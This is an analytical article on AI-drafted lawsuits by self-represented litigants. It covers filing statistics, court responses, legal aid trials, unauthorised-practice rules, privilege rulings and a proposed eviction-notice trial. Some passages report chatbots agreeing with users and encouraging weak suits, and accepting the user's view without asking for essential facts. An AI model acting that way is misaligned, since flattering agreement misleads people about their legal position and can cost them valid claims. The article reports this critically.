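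Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs. It was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing the complaint is much of the work, and largely absent from areas such as patents. The number of cases with lawyers didn't fall, so many of the new plaintiffs may be people who would otherwise not have sued. Shah and Levy also ran a random sample of complaints written by lawyers and laypeople through an AI-text detector. The detector flagged 1% of the complaints from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

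None of this proves that AI caused the increase, as Shah and Levy acknowledge. Zhang and colleagues, who work for a company that publishes tests of legal AI, tried to isolate AI's effect by comparing other cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 court districts. Self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more outside prison than among prisoners, or 5.7 after an adjustment for earlier trends. This rules out causes that affected both groups equally, such as a change in how a court records cases. It doesn't rule out rising consumer debt, which Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts suggests as a cause in Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. Tashea points out that self-represented filings also rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, before chatbots were widely available. The recent rise is several times larger and took three years,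 so AI probably explains at least part of it.

People who sue without a lawyer still rarely win. Shah and Levy found that, among such cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before chatbots arrived and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, and outright wins stayed below 1%. But because there are more cases, the number of settlements per quarter rose from roughly 390 to over 900. This is the most hopeful figure in the study, since a settlement often means that the plaintiff got something, though the data don't include how much.

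*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared complaints that had the statistical marks of AI writing with other complaints from the same period. Self-represented plaintiffs filed all of them as free-form text instead of on a court form, in civil rights cases and a broad group of cases under other federal statutes.

| | AI-style complaints | Other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
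| Plaintiff's first case in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Plaintiff won, where the court gave a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The difference in wins means little because it rests on about three wins in 47 judgments. The difference in dismissals is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show that AI made anyone's case worse. People may turn to AI with weak claims that lawyers have refused, or a chatbot may have encouraged them to sue by agreeing with them. Cohen-Sasson also suggests that AI adds citations when the court wants facts. A complaint about a deposit could cite ten cases and still fail because it omits the tenant's letter.

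Cohen-Sasson calls this access to drafting rather than access to remedies, but also argues that being heard has value even for someone who loses. For the tenant in the deposit case, being heard would be a poor substitute for the penalty she could have won by sending a letter.

Federal courts are also a poor guide to ordinary disputes. State courts hear over 90% of American civil cases, including evictions and most debt claims, under simpler rules. Shah and Levy expect a larger increase there but haven't yet measured it.

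### What judges see

Canadian judges describe much the same change in *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada's courts* (Mach, 2026). They report that filings from self-represented people have become cleaner and longer, and that judges have more to verify. These are impressions, and Canada has too little data to show how common AI use is. Self-representation itself is common. In 65% of family law cases active in 2024 and 2025, at least one party was self-represented at some point.

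Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal was blunter in *1182573 B.C. Ltd. v Gerber*, a ruling of 7 October 2026. A self-represented party had told her that he used AI to prepare his submissions. Griffin wrote that judges "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to people whose AI-generated submissions are irrelevant, and won't always have time to explain why an argument is baseless. She was concerned about long, aggressive and sometimes incomprehensible filings across the court, at least some of which she suspected were AI-generated. She identified no specific AI errors in this party's submissions.

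The added filings are an access problem for other people waiting to be heard. In *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings* (Mach, 2026), Vancouver lawyer Alex Mok said that British Columbia already had too few judges to hear each day's applications, for reasons that go beyond AI. In American federal courts, the number of documents and other events recorded early in self-represented cases had risen by 158% by mid-2025, though Shah and Levy found no sign yet that the cases take longer.

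A good summary might reduce this burden. A tenant who reads that she must make a written demand before she can claim may send one and settle, or realise that she has no case. Nobody has counted how many lawsuits people decide not to bring.

### The case that summaries do not widen access

The main objection to relying on summaries is that people seldom lack only information. In Los Angeles eviction cases in 2023, nearly 92% of landlords had lawyers, compared with about 14% of tenants. More than half of the tenants never filed an answer, the document needed to contest the case, and about a third of cases ended in a default judgment, in which the landlord wins without a contest. Stanford researchers found that tenants struggled with confusing notices, missed deadlines and overlapping websites. A summary of eviction law would reach few of these tenants in time and wouldn't give them a lawyer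 in court.

Thomson Reuters Institute's *Scaling justice* (2026) adds that even accurate information often fails to solve a legal problem without human support, particularly for people who are anxious, ashamed or unable to read well. A tenant may understand that she can demand a penalty and still not send the letter because she is afraid her landlord won't renew her lease.

A confident half-truth can also lead someone to lose a claim they would have won. James Tyminski, an Ohio lawyer, told Law360 about a woman who represented herself in a suit against one of his firm's clients. She filed five or six very long versions of her complaint, which he thinks AI helped to write. The court struck out most of them and then dismissed the case. Tyminski believes that with a lawyer "she would have recovered something". As a lawyer, he has an interest in that view, but he was also conceding that his own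 side might have had to pay.

Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before suing four universities over his son's rejected applications, but none would take the cases. He and his son used AI to write the complaints and have since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of them. Without AI, Zhong would have had no legal help, whereas Tyminski believes a lawyer could have won the Ohio woman's case. A summary or chatbot is therefore most valuable to people whom no lawyer would take on, and most dangerous to those with a good claim who stop looking for help.

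### How far laypeople trust AI advice

People would be safer treating AI advice as a first draft, and some say they do. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a study of public opinion, one respondent would never rely on AI in a legal dispute, while another would use it to find points a person had overlooked.

People seem less cautious in experiments. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) used 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from a British lawyer. In the first experiment, participants, only some of whom knew who had written the advice, rated from 1 to 9 how willing they were to act on it. According to the paper's full title, laypeople can tell the two apart but "still Favour Advice from an LLM".

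The participants were judging other people's problems and had nothing to lose, so they might be more careful with their own. But most of the 153 Reddit accounts of real disputes in *Credible, Not Always Correct* don't mention any checking of the AI's advice. The paper attributes this to people trusting advice that reassures them and sounds like it came from a lawyer. A plain-language summary sounds less like a lawyer, but a publisher's name or a court's crest could also lead people to trust it.

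### Trials in legal aid

Legal aid organisations can give AI to trained staff instead of to the public. In a field study by Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim, 91 legal aid professionals used generative AI for a month. Ninety per cent reported higher productivity, and a quarter called the increase medium to high, according to Law360. A caseworker who can summarise a tenant's file faster may be able to help more tenants. But the staff estimated their own productivity, and the reported results don't show whether more clients got help or any client did better.

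Other projects are at an earlier stage. The Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino, in California, gets more than 100 calls a day from tenants, some of whom need a formal letter asking a landlord to accommodate a disability. Stanford Law School students have worked with the charity on an AI tool to draft these letters. The tool would help with the fourth step as well as the second, because it would give the tenant a letter to send. None of the prototypes from the programme's 2026 round was ready for wide release by that summer.

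Sargeant's review, published in August 2026 for the Nuffield Foundation, found the same gap across the British government's wider use of AI in justice. Only seven of the 45 tools it covered had any public evaluation data. The evidence was mostly about efficiency and task performance, and evaluations had not measured fairness, comprehension or people's experience of the process. Faster courts help people waiting for a decision, as Sargeant accepts, but a tool can save staff time without making the public better informed.

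### Where information ends and advice begins

The law on unauthorised practice also begins to apply when a tenant is told whether she has a claim. In most American states, anyone may provide general legal information, but only a licensed lawyer may apply the law to a particular person's situation. For example, "A tenant must send a written demand before suing" is information, while "Your text message counts as a written demand, so you can sue" is advice. In England and Wales, anyone may give legal advice, and the law restricts only certain work, such as conducting litigation.

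In the United States, a published summary does not count as legal advice because it is the same for every reader. It can also print a rule's conditions as questions, so that a tenant can apply the rule herself. A chatbot that asks her those questions and tells her the result is probably giving legal advice. The American restriction on legal advice therefore limits help with applying the law to one's own situation, which is where laypeople need help most.

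Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, tested how often chatbots give legal advice. They turned each of 65 court decisions on the unauthorised practice of law into a three-part conversation with an invented user, and ran the conversations on 23 models. A language model labelled 58.4% of the 26,910 answers as legal advice. The requests were for things that courts had forbidden non-lawyers to do, so this figure doesn't measure how often chatbots give legal advice in everyday use.

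Newer models gave advice more often. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, did so 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025. Between the two releases, Anthropic removed legal advice from the hazards listed in its constitution, the document that guides how its models behave. Escher and colleagues suspect that the removal is connected to the increase but note that the models differ in other ways.

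Four practising lawyers each reviewed ten of the conversations. Their main complaint was that the chatbots didn't ask for essential facts and accepted the user's view of the problem. When homeowners asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, several models suggested ways to halt it, such as bankruptcy. The reviewer first wanted to know what the owner could afford and whether a delay would help. But the lawyers were comparing the chatbots with competent counsel, and many of these users would have had no counsel.

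It is uncertain how rules against practising law without a licence will be enforced against chatbots. In *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI*, an insurer alleges that ChatGPT practised law by advising a claimant and drafting dozens of her court filings. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is a tool, not a "person" who can practise law. Texas faced a similar question in 1999, when a federal court held that a program for writing wills and other documents amounted to practising law. The state legislature then exempted software that carries a disclaimer. Few states have updated their guidance for chatbots.

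Escher and colleagues want regulators to enforce the existing rules or set standards for chatbots. Others would relax the rules, partly because the rules also protect lawyers from competition. Research cited by Escher and colleagues found that lawyers make more of the complaints than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials see few serious injuries in a year. A ban would protect the tenant whose chatbot gets her text message wrong, but it would leave many tenants with nobody to ask. A narrower rule might work better. It would require any tool that applies the law to someone's facts to ask first about every condition in the statute and to refer unclear cases to a person.

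### Whether chats with a chatbot stay private

A tenant who asks a chatbot about her case may be creating evidence that her landlord can use against her. Two protections in American law could keep the landlord from using it. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer. The work-product doctrine generally protects material that someone prepares for a lawsuit.

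In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work product doctrine protected a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude. Bradley Heppner had consulted the public version of the chatbot after receiving a grand jury subpoena, and agents later found 31 documents recording the exchanges. His lawyers conceded that he had created the documents on his own initiative, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI*. Giving them to his lawyers afterwards didn't make them privileged.

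A federal court in Michigan reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. Steptoe's *Public AI Use Not Privileged* explains that the court treated AI materials a self-represented plaintiff had prepared for her case as work product, and held that using a consumer chatbot didn't waive the protection. The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because Heppner had lawyers and acted without them, whereas the Michigan plaintiff was representing herself. State Bar of Wisconsin's *AI Work Product Protection for Unrepresented Individuals, Not for Lawyers* concludes that the two decisions protect, "at most, the self-represented".

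Even that protection may not cover a tenant who is only wondering about her rights, since she isn't yet preparing for a lawsuit. If she asks a chatbot, "I only phoned him, does that count?", her landlord's lawyer might be able to obtain the message. One advantage of a published summary over a chatbot is that she can read it without revealing anything about her case.

Anyone who asks an AI agent to summarise the other side's evidence could also break a court order by mistake. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, decided on 2 December 2026, a self-represented defendant gave an AI agent access to a folder containing Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that he had uploaded nothing, because the files stayed on his own drive. According to *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026), the judge ruled that giving access counted as submitting the files to AI, and that the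 defendant had broken a court order by not first certifying the required safeguards.

### Who gains least

More poor people are suing in federal court without a lawyer, but most of the new plaintiffs seem to be better off. Courts waive the $405 filing fee for people who declare that they can't pay it. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% before chatbots to 35.9% afterwards. Because the total grew so much, the number with a waiver still rose by about 30%, while the number without one rose by about 70%.

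People who struggle to read gain less from any written summary, even a plain one. A spoken version would help some of them, but a condition is harder to go back and check in a recording. These readers are also likely to find it harder to describe their problem to a chatbot in enough detail to get a useful answer.

AI may not help speakers of all languages equally. Zhong, who speaks English as a second language, called it "a game changer", but he works for one of the companies that build it, and models handle both English and Chinese well. Research cited in *Credible, Not Always Correct* found that models do markedly better on prominent courts and jurisdictions than on obscure ones, because their training data includes more of the relevant texts. A tenant who speaks a minority language and lives in a small jurisdiction could be at a disadvantage for both reasons, and would have more trouble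 noticing a mistake.

People without an internet connection don't benefit directly from an online summary, but it can help them if a library or advice centre prints it, or if the court includes it with the papers it already has to send. A tenant facing eviction, for example, may get more help from a clear paragraph sent with the court papers than from a better summary on a website.

### A trial that would measure results

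*Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court* (Bernal and Caspi, 2026) describes a trial under way in Los Angeles. The registered plan assigns 20,000 eviction cases to ten groups by the last digit of the case number. Depending on the group, tenants receive the current notice or a redesigned one, with or without links to the case documents or an online answer form, and with or without text-message reminders. The researchers will use court records to check whether the tenant filed an answer, got a lawyer, lost by default or faced an eviction order. No group receives an AI summary, but the design could also be used to test one.

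In the deposit case, if a public register records when each landlord registered a deposit, researchers could use it to identify tenants whose deposits were registered late and randomly assign them to three groups. The first would get a letter with a link to the judgment. The second would also get a plain-language AI summary that a lawyer had checked, and the third would get all of this and a phone call from an adviser. Comparing the last two groups would show how much the adviser's help adds. Sending unchecked summaries to people with real claims would be hard to justify, so researchers should test those on invented cases.

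| Step | Measure |
|---|---|
| Finding | Share of tenants who open the judgment or the summary |
| Understanding | Answers to short questions from a random sample in each group |
| Seeing that it applies | Whether they can say correctly if they have a claim and what is missing |
| Acting | Share who send a written demand, and share who sue without one |
| Result | Money received within a year, minus fees and costs |

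Suppose 10% of tenants in the first group recover a penalty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 13%, each group needs about 1,800 tenants. But if only a third of tenants open the summary, a gain of three percentage points among those readers raises the whole group's rate by only one point, and each group needs about 14,700 tenants. The researchers should still count everyone, including tenants who never open the summary, because those who open it are probably the ones most likely to claim anyway.

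Tenants in the first group could ask a chatbot about the judgment, and many would. This makes the comparison more realistic, since a publisher needs to know what its summary adds to the help people already have. The trial should also record how much court time each claim takes, which would test Griffin's concern, and how many tenants lose because they sued without first sending a demand letter. If a summary raised the average payment but also led more tenants to sue without sending the letter, the publisher would know to rewrite the sentence about it.
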